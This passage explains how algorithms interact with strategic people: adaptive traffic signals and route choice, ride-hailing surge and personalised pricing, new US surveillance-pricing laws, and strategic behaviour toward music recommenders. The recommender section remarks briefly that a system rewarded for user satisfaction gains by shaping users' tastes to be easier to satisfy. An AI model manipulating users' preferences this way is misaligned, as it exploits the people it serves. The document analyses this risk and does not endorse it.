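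Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, trained such a program on a simulated four-way junction. They compared it with actuated signals, which extend or end a green when detectors register vehicles. They had optimised these signals for each traffic pattern. On the pattern used in training, the program cut average delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the movement. When the researchers switched to a very different pattern, a version trained only on the original one did worse than the actuated signals on two eastbound movements. A version trained on three patterns still beat the actuated signals on most movements.

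The drivers in this study could not change route or stay at home, because there was only one junction and each traffic pattern fixed the hourly number of vehicles making each movement. The program coped with demand that changed for outside reasons, but the study did not test demand that changes because of the signals. Training on varied patterns might help there too, if some of them resemble the traffic its timings would produce. But the program had no chance to learn that some timings lead to better traffic patterns than others.

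### How a signal can reinforce its own mistake

Imagine two equally wide roads, A and B, that lead to the same junction. Every night a program sets each road's share of the green equal to its share of that day's traffic, which is what Webster's method prescribes for equal roads. Drivers respond as follows:

tomorrow's share on A = 0.5 + k × (A's green share − 0.5)

Here k measures how strongly traffic responds to green time. If k is 0.6, ten extra percentage points of green time attract six extra percentage points of traffic. Suppose roadworks on B have just ended, leaving 70 per cent of the traffic on A.

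| | Share on A if k = 0.6 | Share on A if k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Today** | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| **After one day** | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| **After two days** | 0.572 | 0.892 |
| **After three days** | 0.543 | 1.00 |

The distance from an even split changes by a factor of k each day, so k plays the same role as ρ in the theory of retraining. The effect of the roadworks fades if k is below 1, but if k is above 1 it grows until everybody uses A (the formula gives 1.05 on the third day, but a share can't exceed 1). The traffic counts would support the program's decision every day, since A really is busier.

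Smith and Mounce (2011), in *A splitting rate model of traffic re-routeing and traffic control*, worked out when this happens in a fuller model with the same two roads. More traffic on a road slows the drive along it, which pushes drivers towards the other road. The wait at the signal has the opposite effect. Because green follows traffic, a road with twice as much traffic as the other has half the wait. As total traffic approaches the junction's capacity, waiting matters more, and the even split becomes unstable once total traffic exceeds

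s − 4b/(as)

where s is each road's saturation flow, a is the time that each extra vehicle a minute adds to the drive along a road, and b is a constant in the formula for waiting time. With values that Liu and Smith use (s = 30 vehicles a minute, a = 0.006 and b = 0.5), the threshold is 18.9 vehicles a minute.

An even split can still break down below the threshold. At 15 vehicles a minute, traffic returns to an even split only if neither road starts with more than about 75 per cent of the vehicles; otherwise, everybody ends up on one road.

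In this symmetrical case, putting everyone on one road adds little delay. At 22 vehicles a minute, the trip takes about a second longer than with an even split, and above 24.4 vehicles a minute it is quicker. A city should worry more that a chance disturbance can decide which street gets all the traffic. If the roads differ in width, as in Smith's paradox, the delay can be far longer.

### Smith's answer: weight delay by capacity

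Mike Smith, the mathematician after whom the paradox is named, proposed a different rule in 1979, known as *P0*. It gives each approach a *pressure*:

pressure = saturation flow × average delay at the signal

The program moves green time from the approach with lower pressure to the one with higher pressure until the pressures are equal or one approach is down to its minimum green time. It needs only each road's capacity and delay, not a forecast of drivers' behaviour.

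In Smith's paradox, both roads take a minute when empty, so once drivers' route choices have made the trip times equal, the delays at the signal are equal too. The wide road can let through twice as many vehicles, so it has twice the pressure. P0 therefore moves green time towards the wide road, the opposite of what the traditional rule did.

P0 also works better than proportional green on two equal roads. Suppose 15 vehicles arrive each minute and 70 per cent of them use A, which puts 10.5 on A and 4.5 on B. Proportional green gives A capacity for 21 vehicles and B capacity for 9, so A has more spare capacity and a shorter wait, which attracts more drivers. With a delay formula in which waiting depends only on spare capacity, P0 gives A 60 per cent of the green. The capacities are then 18 and 12, so each road has room for 7.5 more vehicles and the waits are equal. A is still more congested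 along its length, so drivers drift back to B. When Liu and Smith computed how traffic would shift under this formula, P0 led to an even split from every starting point they plotted, while proportional green drove traffic away from an even split.

Smith, Liu and Mounce (2015), in *Traffic control and route choice; capacity maximization and stability*, extended the result to general networks. They assumed that each day some drivers may switch, but only to a route that was quicker the day before, and that some green time may switch, but only to a group of movements under higher pressure. Under these assumptions and fairly general conditions, P0 keeps traffic within capacity and travel times bounded if the network can carry the demand.

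This result is notable because *max-pressure* control, another modern method, can fail when drivers choose their own routes. Max-pressure gives green to the movements with the longest queues relative to the queues on the roads they lead into. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) states that it keeps queues bounded for every level of demand that any signal control could handle. However, this guarantee takes the demand as given. Smith and colleagues constructed a single-junction network where a modified version of max-pressure lets queues grow forever once drivers keep switching to quicker routes, even though the junction could serve everyone. *Traffic control which maximises network throughput* (2019) also found that max-pressure does not always maximise throughput when drivers choose their own routes, while P0 did maximise it in the network it examined.

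The proofs for P0 leave out queues long enough to block other junctions. *Adjustment process of decentralised signal control policies with route choices* (Satsukawa, Iryo and colleagues, 2025) also found that P0 can lead to different results at the same level of demand. The paper simulated a short road that takes 30 seconds when empty and a longer one that takes 60 but can carry twice as much traffic. As demand rises towards a peak, drivers stay on the short road until it becomes too slow, then many switch to the long one and P0 shifts green time to it. When demand falls again, the drivers and the green time stay on the long road, even at demand levels where total travel time was lower while demand was rising. An engineer who tested P0 only during the morning build-up would miss this effect.

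### When better signals bring more cars

All of these models hold the number of drivers fixed, but when driving gets easier, people also drive on trips they would otherwise have made by bus or not at all. Jiang and colleagues included this effect, called *induced demand*, in their Denver study through two assumptions.

First, travellers learn gradually. Each day, the travel time they expect for a drive moves one-third of the way towards that day's actual travel time. If a trip becomes nine minutes slower and stays that way, they expect three extra minutes after one day, five after two and just over six after three.

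Second, the expected cost determines how many people drive between each origin and destination:

trips = F₀ + (F₁ − F₀) × e^(3(c₁ − c))

F₀ is the number of trips that people make by car whatever the delay, F₁ is the number they make at a reference cost c₁, and c is the cost they now expect, in hours. Optional trips fall by 39 per cent if people expect ten minutes more than the reference, and rise by 65 per cent if they expect ten minutes less.

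The signals' objective, J, is the total benefit of completed trips minus their total travel time. Jiang and colleagues set the benefit of a trip at twice the time it would take on empty roads. A trip therefore raises J if its delay is shorter than its empty-road time, and lowers J if the delay is longer.

To improve a plan, an engineer needs to know how J changes when a green time x gets slightly longer. The answer has two parts:

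dJ/dx = ∂J/∂x + (∂J/∂F) × (dF/dx)

The first part is the effect when the number of trips, F, stays fixed but drivers can change route. The second is the effect of the trips that the new timing eventually adds or removes. Suppose one more second of green would raise J by 10 with today's trips, but would in time attract four more drivers, each of whom lowers J by 3. The two parts are +10 and −12, so the extra second lowers J by 2 in the long run.

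Jiang and colleagues leave out the second part, because nobody knows how demand in a real city responds to each signal. Their method therefore aims only for a performatively stable plan, one that suits the traffic it produces. The bus company that cut its service to nothing had left out the same part. Their daily routine has five steps:

1. Measure the day's traffic and estimate the trips between each origin and destination.
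2. Simulate 50 random variations of the current plan, all with those trips.
3. Estimate from the results how each green time affects J and the waiting at each junction.
4. Move the green times a small distance in the direction that helps, within their minimum and maximum.
5. Run the new plan the next day, when travellers adapt to it.

### What happened in simulated Denver

The simulated network has 39 junctions with signals, and the method controls 28 of them. Every signal cycle lasts 90 seconds. The test simulates an hour of traffic a day for 60 days, after a 60-day run-in with the original timings.

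Jiang and colleagues compared their small daily steps with the original plan, which mostly gave equal green times, and with two other methods. They tested three versions of Webster's method, applying it once, applying it every day, and moving only part of the way towards its new timing each day. The other method was TuRBO, a program that searches widely for the best plan for a given demand. They ran it either only at the start, or at the start and again on days 15, 30 and 45.

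Every method improved on the original plan. The small daily steps gave the best results for J, throughput, queues and waiting, and the timings and demand ended up varying less from day to day. With these steps, average delay on day 60 was at most 10 seconds per vehicle at 16 of the 28 junctions, between 10 and 20 seconds at 11, and slightly over 20 seconds at one. With a single run of TuRBO, only 11 junctions had an average delay of at most 10 seconds.

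In a separate test, the researchers ran each method's day-50 plan with the same demand. The table gives the average waiting time per trip in seconds. Light demand is half the demand that had developed under the small daily steps, and heavy demand is double it.

| Plan | Starting demand | Light demand | Heavy demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 248.7 | 237.1 | 339.8 |
| **Webster, once** | 228.5 | 214.5 | 291.1 |
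| **Webster, daily** | 230.1 | 205.7 | 271.6 |
| **Webster, daily partial moves** | 219.3 | 203.4 | 282.6 |
| **TuRBO, once** | 225.4 | 207.5 | 272.1 |
| **TuRBO, every 15 days** | 223.7 | 195.6 | 284.6 |
| **Small daily steps** | 218.8 | 184.4 | 263.5 |

Compared with the original plan, the small daily steps cut waiting by 12 per cent at the starting demand and by 22 per cent at both light and heavy demand. Webster's method with partial moves was only half a second behind at the starting demand. The gap was larger at light and heavy demand, but both of those patterns came from the small-step method's own run, which may have favoured it.

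Surprisingly, running TuRBO every 15 days did worse over the 60 days than running it once. Average delays at three junctions rose to between 35 and 55 seconds, and throughput fell. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that repeatedly searching for a final optimum has limits, but they did not test the cause.

The daily version of Webster's method also made large changes of plan and performed about as well as the version with partial moves, so large changes cannot be the whole explanation. The interval also seems long enough, because travellers in this model complete over 99 per cent of their adjustment to a steady change within 15 days. A likelier explanation is that each search fitted the plan closely to one day's fluctuating demand, and that plan then stayed in place for two weeks. Small daily steps would average out these fluctuations. Chance may also have played a part, since the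 study reports only one 60-day run for each method.

The missing demand term matters more than the good results suggest. J was negative for every plan in the fixed-demand test, meaning delays exceeded the time the same trips would take on empty roads. In such heavy congestion an additional driver probably lowers J, so the extra trips that better signals attract would cancel some of the improvement. The study can't show how much better a plan that accounted for these extra trips would be.

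The travellers are also simulated, and the researchers chose how strongly they respond. The results changed little when demand estimates were off by up to 10 per cent and route predictions were imperfect, but the published tests do not vary the strength of the demand response or measure crashes.

### Signs that drivers learn to trust or ignore

A city can also influence routes by advising drivers. Satsukawa and colleagues suggest guiding them back to the shorter road after the peak, when P0 might otherwise leave them on the longer one. This works only if drivers follow the advice, which depends on their experience of it.

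Han, Mascia and colleagues (2018), in *Day-to-day dynamic traffic assignment model with variable message signs*, simulated this learning in the west end of Glasgow. An electronic sign recommends Dumbarton Road to drivers who would otherwise use the congested Byres Road. *Compliance* is the share of those drivers who switch. In one version of the model, their expected saving on each day is 70 per cent of the previous expectation plus 30 per cent of the latest actual saving. Compliance then follows from the expected saving X, in seconds:

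compliance = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.02X))

Half of the drivers comply if they expect no difference in travel time. Compliance rises to 77 per cent if they expect to save a minute and falls to 23 per cent if they expect to lose one.

For one group of drivers, the route recommended by the sign was slower than their usual route for the first 40 days. As the usual route became more congested, the recommended route became faster and compliance rose, levelling off after about 100 days. In another group, drivers who followed the sign congested the recommended route. It became slower than the usual route three times between days 100 and 200, and compliance fell each time.

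Unlike proportional green, which reinforces itself, a sign recommending a route becomes wrong if many drivers obey it, because the route fills up. Compliance in the first few weeks is therefore a poor guide to later compliance, and an operator should change the message as the recommended route fills.

Traffic and compliance both settled in a version where drivers gave the sign no credit for savings of less than 200 seconds, but not in every version. The results depended heavily on how sharply compliance responds to expected savings, which Han and colleagues had not yet calibrated with data from real drivers. One version also assumes that drivers know the travel time on the route they did not take, which is more plausible for drivers with navigation apps than for those without.

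### The engineer's choices

The first decision is what to optimise. *Signal Timing Under Saturated Conditions*, an older guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, recommends minimising delay only in moderate traffic. When queues grow from one cycle to the next, measured delay depends mainly on how long it is measured. In those conditions, the guide recommends maximising throughput and, if that isn't enough, holding queues where they do the least damage.

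Induced demand is another reason for caution about delay, because a city can reduce average delay by making people give up their trips. An objective like J at least counts the benefit of those trips. A city may also want to divert traffic, as Fremont did. The experts whom FHWA interviewed listed shortening the green on minor roads as a way to do this, but commented that it "usually doesn't work". Fremont's figures suggest that slowing signals can work, but they came without a comparison.

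The engineer must next choose how far to move the timings at each update. Small steps help when a system overshoots, as the seller's prices did, but they cannot correct a rule that pushes in the wrong direction. In the two-road example with k = 1.4, moving the green only a quarter of the way towards the latest traffic share reduces the daily growth of the imbalance from 40 per cent to 10. Everybody still ends up on one road, but the delay gives the engineer time to notice the drift and estimate k. If five extra points of green on A eventually bring seven extra points of traffic, k is 1.4, and the engineer should switch to a rule such as P0.

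The interval between updates should depend on how quickly drivers adapt, which is uncertain. The Denver model assumes that travellers complete 87 per cent of their adjustment within five days if conditions hold steady. Smith and Mounce point out that even with two routes and a simple model, it is unclear how many drivers will switch from one day to the next. An engineer can instead keep a plan until traffic counts stop drifting in one direction, then base the next plan on the average of several days' counts.

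Finally, limits on green time can contain an unnoticed mistake. In the two-road example, capping either road's green at 60 per cent stops A's traffic at 64 per cent, even with k at 1.4. Minimum greens protect people whom the objective counts too little. The Denver simulation allowed greens as short as five seconds, but a pedestrian walking at 3.5 feet a second needs more than eleven to cross a 40-foot street. In one test by Kwesiga and colleagues, left turns used by only 60 vehicles an hour had slightly longer delays than under actuated signals, because the program's score counted only total delay. P0 can also shrink a road's green to the minimum, as happens to the short road in the example by Satsukawa and colleagues when demand nears capacity. Whoever sets the minimum then decides how long anyone still using that road has to wait.

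## Setting prices and pay when people respond strategically

*Dynamic pricing* means changing a price as supply and demand change. Ride-hailing companies use a form of it called *surge pricing*. When more people in an area want rides than there are drivers available, the app raises fares there, and usually drivers' pay as well. *Personalised pricing*, which critics call surveillance pricing, means charging people different amounts for the same thing based on data about them.

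The buyers in the weekly price example remembered only what they had paid the week before. Real buyers can also wait, shop elsewhere or hide their data, while drivers can head for areas with surge pricing, turn down trips or log off together. Which of these responses benefit them depends largely on whether the price is based on overall demand or on the individual.

### Telling the two kinds of price apart

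If a price follows demand, two people who ask for the same thing at the same place and time should in principle see the same price. The retail analyst Neil Saunders distinguishes dynamic prices this way in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), saying that they fluctuate for everyone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, takes a similar view in its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). It accepts that fares may differ between adjoining neighbourhoods, and that insurance and credit have to cost some people more because the risk of serving them differs.

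The test is harder to run on a ride-hailing app. In a complaint to the FTC about the discounts that Uber and Lyft advertise, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) quoted Uber's reply that its prices change "nearly every second", so testers could not be sure of making their requests at the same moment. A price gap between two phones might then come from a change in demand, or from the person or the phone. Testers could repeat the comparison many times and alternate who asks first. Changes in demand would then mostly cancel out, and any remaining gap would point to the person or the phone.

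Even when people really are shown different prices, the cause need not be personal data. In December 2025, Consumer Reports, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union published a test in which 437 volunteers put the same groceries into Instacart baskets. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest price for an item was up to 23 per cent above the lowest. The volunteers had no way to see why the prices differed. Instacart replied that it had varied them at random, without using personal data, and soon ended the practice.

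### Waiting out a surge, chasing one and creating one

A rider who would pay $2 to avoid a ten-minute delay is better off waiting ten minutes if the fare is likely to drop by more than $2 in that time. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2021) cites work by Chen and Hu on prices that give nobody a reason to wait, because they change over time only as much as people would pay to avoid waiting. This theoretical result does not show how many riders actually wait for a lower fare. A company that treats every rider who closes the app as lost will underestimate demand a few minutes later.

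Drivers, by contrast, seek out high prices. Uber's app shows free drivers a map of where pay is raised, and there is good evidence that they act on it. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners* (Lu, Frazier and Kislev, 2018) used a fault that hid the map from some drivers in ten cities while others could still see it. Drivers who could see the map moved towards the higher-paying areas more often and earned more from surge trips. Since the fault had nothing to do with where drivers wanted to go, this is close to a proper experiment, although it measures only short-run effects.

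Besbes and colleagues modelled a sudden local rise in demand and found that the optimal prices can send some drivers away from the busy area. If too many drivers head for the same surge, it may also be over by the time they arrive.

Drivers can also create a surge by logging off together, but the evidence for this is anecdotal. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps for a few minutes before planes landed and switching them back on once the fare had risen. The report doesn't show how common the trick is or how much drivers earn from it on average.

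### Why a driver might refuse a trip

Of drivers' strategic responses, refusing trips has the best-developed theory. A driver who accepts only lucrative requests earns more, but the rest fall to other drivers, and riders wait longer while the app looks for someone willing. Garg and Nazerzadeh ask which pay rules prevent this. They call a rule incentive compatible if accepting every request maximizes a driver's long-run earnings.

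They begin with constant conditions, in which requests keep arriving at the same average rate and pay never changes. A driver's long-run earnings per minute are then

average pay per accepted trip ÷ (average wait for an acceptable trip + average trip length)

A driver who is choosy about trips gets higher average pay per trip or shorter trips, but waits longer without pay. Garg and Nazerzadeh prove that the best strategy is to accept every trip whose pay per minute exceeds some threshold. If every trip pays the same per minute, this means accepting either all trips or none, and accepting none earns nothing, so the driver accepts them all.

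Suppose an available driver gets a request every four minutes on average. Half the requests are for 10-minute trips and half are for 40-minute trips, and pay is $0.50 a minute. The first column of figures below shows hourly earnings under that rule, and the second shows hourly earnings when $10 is permanently added to the pay for every trip.

| The driver accepts | $0.50 a minute | $0.50 a minute plus $10 a trip |
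|---|---|---|
| **Every trip** | $25.86 | $46.55 |
| **Only 40-minute trips** | $25.00 | $37.50 |
| **Only 10-minute trips** | $16.67 | $50.00 |

When pay is proportional to trip length, the driver does best by accepting every trip. Doubling the rate would double every figure in the column and leave their order unchanged, so a permanent surge that multiplied pay would also be incentive compatible. The permanent flat bonus is not, because it makes short trips so attractive that the driver does better by refusing the long ones.

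The result reverses when surges are temporary, as real ones are. Garg and Nazerzadeh's second model switches at random between normal and surge conditions, and a driver's pay depends on the conditions when the trip starts. A driver who starts a long trip during a surge therefore keeps earning the high rate after the surge ends.

Suppose that base pay is $0.50 a minute, a surge doubles it, and the surge will last 10 more minutes. To keep the sums simple, the driver never waits between trips. Over the next 40 minutes:

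- A 10-minute trip earns $10, and 30 minutes of normal work afterwards earns $15, for a total of $25.
- One 40-minute trip earns $40.

The driver should refuse the short trip and wait for a long one, even if that takes a few minutes. Before a surge, the driver should refuse the long trip instead. If pay will double in 10 minutes and stay doubled for half an hour, a 40-minute trip accepted now earns $20, while a 10-minute trip followed by surge work earns $35. Garg and Nazerzadeh prove more generally that when surges come and go, multiplied pay can reward drivers for refusing short trips during a surge and long trips outside it.

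### What a flat bonus repairs

If the platform replaces the doubling with a flat $10 for any trip that starts during the surge, the driver has no reason to prefer one trip over the other. The 10-minute trip earns $5 plus $10, and the normal work that follows brings the total to $30. The 40-minute trip earns $20 plus $10, which is also $30.

This works without paying drivers less. Doubling adds $5 to the short trip and $20 to the long one, so if both are equally common, a flat bonus of $12.50 per trip costs the platform the same. Both choices then earn $32.50. A flat bonus works here because either trip uses up the rest of the surge, so the driver gives up the same opportunity by accepting either one.

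Shorter trips upset the balance. A driver who fits in two 5-minute trips before the surge ends collects the $10 twice and earns $40 over the 40 minutes. The ideal bonus therefore rises with length for short trips and levels off for long ones. If a surge ends at random, after 10 more minutes on average, then a trip of τ minutes uses up this many minutes of it on average:

10 × (1 − e^(−τ/10))

Suppose each minute of surge is worth an extra $1 to a free driver. The following bonus then exactly makes up for the surge time used.

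| Trip length | Bonus | Bonus per minute |
|---|---|---|
| **5 minutes** | $3.93 | $0.79 |
| **10 minutes** | $6.32 | $0.63 |
| **20 minutes** | $8.65 | $0.43 |
| **40 minutes** | $9.82 | $0.25 |

Between 20 and 40 minutes the bonus hardly changes, so a flat amount comes close. Garg and Nazerzadeh also derive incentive-compatible payments for their fuller model, in which surges can return. These payments, too, are higher per minute for short surge trips than for long ones. Uber's "additive" surge, which replaced the multiplied version, approximates them with a constant bonus and an adjustment for very long trips. In Garg and Nazerzadeh's numerical tests, the additive version was incentive compatible under more of the relevant conditions than the multiplied one, and they report consistent evidence in data from RideAustin, a ride-hailing service in Texas.

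One of the two authors worked at Uber, and the paper describes itself as the theory behind Uber's new rule, so it is not an outside assessment. Anyone can check the mathematics, but it assumes that the driver knows each trip's length and pay before deciding, can refuse without penalty, and doesn't care where the trip ends. In practice a driver may turn down a well-paid ride because it ends in a suburb with no return fare.

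A surge bonus also doesn't fully remove the incentive to turn down long trips before a surge. In the example where a surge is 10 minutes away, a driver who takes the short trip and then a 30-minute surge trip with the $10 bonus earns $30, still more than the $20 from the long trip. To remove that incentive, the platform would have to pay extra for long trips in normal times. The theory models only a single driver's choices, so it offers no protection against a group that logs off together.

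### Who gains from surge pricing

Economists argue that surge pricing can keep pick-ups short when requests outnumber free drivers. Without it, the nearest free driver at such times is often far away. If a typical ride takes 15 minutes and the pick-up takes 5, a driver can serve three riders an hour. If the pick-up takes 15, the driver serves only two, so even fewer drivers are free and pick-ups get longer still. Economists call this cycle a wild goose chase. A higher fare can prevent it by persuading some riders to wait or take the bus, and higher pay can bring out more drivers. Those who still want a ride get one sooner, and drivers spend more time with a passenger.

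Theorists disagree about how much of this benefit requires prices that change. Garg and Nazerzadeh cite a model by Banerjee and colleagues in which surge pricing produces no more trips or revenue than the best fixed price, though it performs better when the operator has misjudged conditions. They contrast this with Cachon and colleagues' conclusion that everyone in the market can gain from surge pricing when drivers choose their own hours. Surge pricing's robustness in the first model is a serious advantage, because operators seldom know the best fixed price.

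Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, used Uber's records from Houston to estimate who gains from surge pricing. Compared with a uniform price, it left riders better off, drivers as a group slightly worse off, and Uber's short-run profits slightly lower. The comparison comes from a model fitted to the data, since Houston never went without surge pricing for long enough to observe the alternative. The estimates still conflict with common arguments on both sides, since critics usually worry about riders and defenders usually say that drivers gain.

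People can also object to surge pricing on principle, because it gives rides to those willing to pay most, and willingness to pay depends partly on wealth. Economists often count this as giving rides to the people who value them most, but a hospital cleaner going home at 2 a.m. may need the ride more than the banker who outbids them. A queue would at least treat the two alike, although both might wait a long time.

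Evidence on pay under newer algorithms is less favourable. Binns, Stein and colleagues (*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, 2025) worked with drivers and union organisers in the United Kingdom to analyse 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers, before and after the company introduced dynamic pricing there. After the change, drivers' pay fell and became less predictable and more unequal. Uber's share of the fare rose, and drivers spent more time waiting for jobs.

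The study followed the same drivers for years, so its results can't be due to different drivers replacing them. But these drivers chose to share their data and may be unusual, and the study had no comparable group whose pay rule stayed the same. If more drivers joined Uber during those years, that alone could have lengthened the waits. Growth in the number of drivers is a weaker explanation for the rise in Uber's share, because the company decides how to divide each fare.

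These results are compatible with a well-designed surge bonus. Garg and Nazerzadeh's model treats the driver's pay separately from the rider's fare, so a platform can make every trip equally worth accepting and still keep a larger cut of every fare. Incentive compatibility determines how pay should vary between trips, but it doesn't determine the overall level of pay or whether the job is safe, which matters for delivery riders racing a deadline.

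### What personalised prices do to buyers

A seller that knows the most each customer would pay can charge exactly that. The effect on customers depends heavily on how good the seller's data is. Suppose that Ana would pay up to $20 for an item, Ben $12 and Cleo $7, and that the item costs the seller nothing to supply. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, it earns the most at $12. If it can only tell Ana apart from the other two, it charges her $20 and them $7. With perfect data, it charges Ana $20, Ben $12 and Cleo $7.

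| | One price | Two groups | Perfect data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana pays** | $12 | $20 | $20 |
| **Ben pays** | $12 | $7 | $12 |
| **Cleo pays** | Doesn't buy | $7 | $7 |
| **Seller's revenue** | $24 | $34 | $39 |
| **Customers' total saving on what they would have paid** | $8 | $5 | $0 |

Rough personalisation helps Ben, costs Ana more than Ben gains, and lets Cleo buy. With perfect personalisation, everyone buys, but the seller keeps all the benefit. Similarly, the research that the FTC summarises in its draft statement finds that profits tend to rise, some customers gain while others lose, and customers are less likely to benefit as the methods get more sophisticated. Competition limits how far a seller can go, but not in a straightforward way. The FTC cites a model by Rhodes and Zhou in which customers can be worse off when only some firms personalise than when all do or none does.

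The best-known field test is *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* by Dubé and Misra (2023). They worked with a recruitment website that charges businesses to advertise jobs. They assigned prices to new customers at random, used the results to train a personalised pricing rule, and then tested it on other customers. They estimated that the rule would raise profits by 19 per cent over the best single price. More than 60 per cent of customers benefited, but customers as a group were worse off. This is strong evidence that personalised pricing can raise profits, but the customers were businesses buying a service, and shoppers may react differently on learning that a neighbour paid less.

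Public evidence about ordinary shops consists mostly of single cases. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, collects several. A whistleblower from a ride-hailing company described higher fares for people with low phone batteries. A San Francisco reporter changed a browser's apparent location and found that the same New York hotel rooms were cheaper for people in Phoenix and the Midwest. Campaigners accuse the supermarket chain Kroger of personalising prices, which the company denies.

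Accounts of even a well-known case disagree on the details. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, reports that Target's app showed a television at $499 inside a shop and $599 in its car park. Smalley, describing a $5 million settlement that Target paid in 2022 over location-based prices in its app, says the prices were lower in the car park. In both accounts, the price depended on the phone's location. Saunders thinks the practice is still uncommon among mainstream retailers, and the FTC says nobody understands its extent well.

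People who suspect that a price has been personalized can hide their data. The FTC lists several options, including private browsing, virtual private networks (which disguise a user's location), switching to another retailer and not buying, but offers no evidence of how many people use them. The hotel case suggests that disguising one's location can sometimes save money.

Hiding also affects other customers. If Ana alone passes for someone like Ben, she pays $7 instead of $20. If everyone like her does the same, the seller can no longer separate the groups and goes back to charging $12, so Ben pays more and Cleo stops buying. An operator should therefore expect a personalised rule to lose accuracy as customers learn about it, and the customers who protect themselves may not be those who most need the lower price.

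### When the offer depends on the worker's past choices

Companies can also tailor pay to the individual. Smalley (2026) reports in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is concerned that firms may estimate the lowest pay each worker will accept. James (2026) reports in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that offers to drivers may depend on how they use their phones or which earlier offers they accepted. Among other things, the agency hopes to learn how often companies do this.

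If a driver's decisions affect later offers, the theory of trip rejection no longer applies as it stands, because Garg and Nazerzadeh assume that they don't. Suppose a driver who usually gets $8 for a certain trip accepts $6, and the platform concludes that $6 is enough. If it then offers $6 instead of $8 for the next 20 such trips, accepting that one offer costs the driver $40. Refusing it would have meant losing at most $6 and waiting a while for another trip. A patient driver would therefore turn down reasonable offers to keep future ones high, but a driver who needs money today could not afford to.

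A platform that wants drivers to accept every trip therefore has a practical reason, apart from fairness, to keep acceptance records out of the pay formula. It could make a promise to do so credible by letting outsiders audit the formula's inputs. Comparing drivers' payslips would help less, because two drivers seldom get the same request at the same moment.

### What the law allows

American lawmakers have mostly targeted prices that depend on who is buying and left surge pricing alone. Saunders suggests why the public might accept that distinction. Cars and airline seats are scarce at busy times, so a higher price has an understandable purpose, whereas a supermarket usually has plenty of everything.

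Seattle was the first US city to act. Its council passed a ban 7–2 (KIRO 7, *City of Seattle votes to ban grocery retailers from using personal data*, 2026), and Mayor Katie Wilson signed it on 5 October 2026. The law covers only large grocery retailers, online and in shops (Lynch, *Seattle Mayor Wilson signs first-of-its-kind grocery pricing law*, 2026). They may not use information such as race, employment status, browsing history or conversations with chatbots to change what a customer pays. Ordinary coupons and open discounts for groups such as veterans remain legal.

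New York City's bill is much broader and applies to businesses generally. The council passed it by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November. According to *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, by the privacy group EPIC, the bill defines surveillance pricing as using an algorithm and personal data to offer customers different prices for the same good or service. That definition would exclude a surge fare that is the same for everyone, but it would probably cover a fare that rose as a customer's phone battery ran down. The city could fine a company up to $1,000 for each violation. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote but, according to Marketplace, had not signed the bill by 17 November. Under the city's charter, a bill also becomes law if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it within 30 days.

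New York State's legislature passed a similar ban in June and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul, Campbell (2026) reports in *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive*. Hochul had not signed it by 13 November, and Smalley reports that supporters feared she would weaken it through amendments even if she did. Since November 2025, a separate state law has required many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey have enacted bans. According to EPIC, New Jersey's covers groceries and lets individuals sue. Mondaq's *Amidst Uncertainty From FTC, States Zero In On Dynamic And Algorithmic Pricing* reports that California's justice department is instead investigating personalised pricing under existing privacy law.

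The FTC cannot ban personalised pricing outright, because Congress has not given it that power. Its draft statement of 19 August relies on the general prohibition of unfair or deceptive practices. In the agency's view, where customers reasonably expect everyone to be charged the same price, a business should disclose that the price is personalised, the basis for it and the types of data used, and would probably break the law if it did not. The public could comment until 18 September, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing, Seeks Public Comment* (2026). A final statement would explain how the agency intends to enforce existing law and would not create a new offence.

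Disclosure gives customers a reason to compare prices or hide their data, so it works best for people with the time and skill to do so. A ban protects everyone it covers but also removes Ben's lower price, unless the seller can call it a discount. New York City's bill exempts discounts that are "legitimate and transparent", including loyalty schemes. A seller could set a list price of $20 and send Ben and Cleo a coupon for $13, which would reproduce the prices in the two-group example. Whether that is legal would depend on how strictly the city reads those words. Consumer Reports raises a related problem with ride-hailing: if the price changes every second, there is no dependable original price to discount.

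As reported, these bans concern what customers pay. An inquiry that the FTC (2026) opened on 28 October also covers workers' pay. The agency ordered nine companies, including Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart, to explain how they set prices and, if they use gig workers, how they set pay. Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to reply, so most replies should arrive around mid-December. The inquiry does not mean the FTC has found wrongdoing, but it could give the agency a direct record of which data go into a price or a pay offer, which volunteers with phones have lacked.

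## Designing recommenders for users who adapt and whose tastes change

A driver might turn down a $6 trip so that the app won't learn to offer $6. People treat their feeds in a similar way. They skip a song they enjoy, or "like" one they don't enjoy, to influence what the recommender plays next, so the operator's data reflect users' strategies as well as their tastes. Even if every click were sincere, a recommender can also change what people like, so a system rewarded for satisfying its users gains if it makes them easier to satisfy.

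### Clicks meant for the algorithm

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, looked for such tactics with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, excluding those who had technical trouble, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose every song at random, regardless of what participants did, and only the instructions differed.

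At the start, the researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they split everyone into three new groups. One read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another read that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and the third read nothing about the algorithm.

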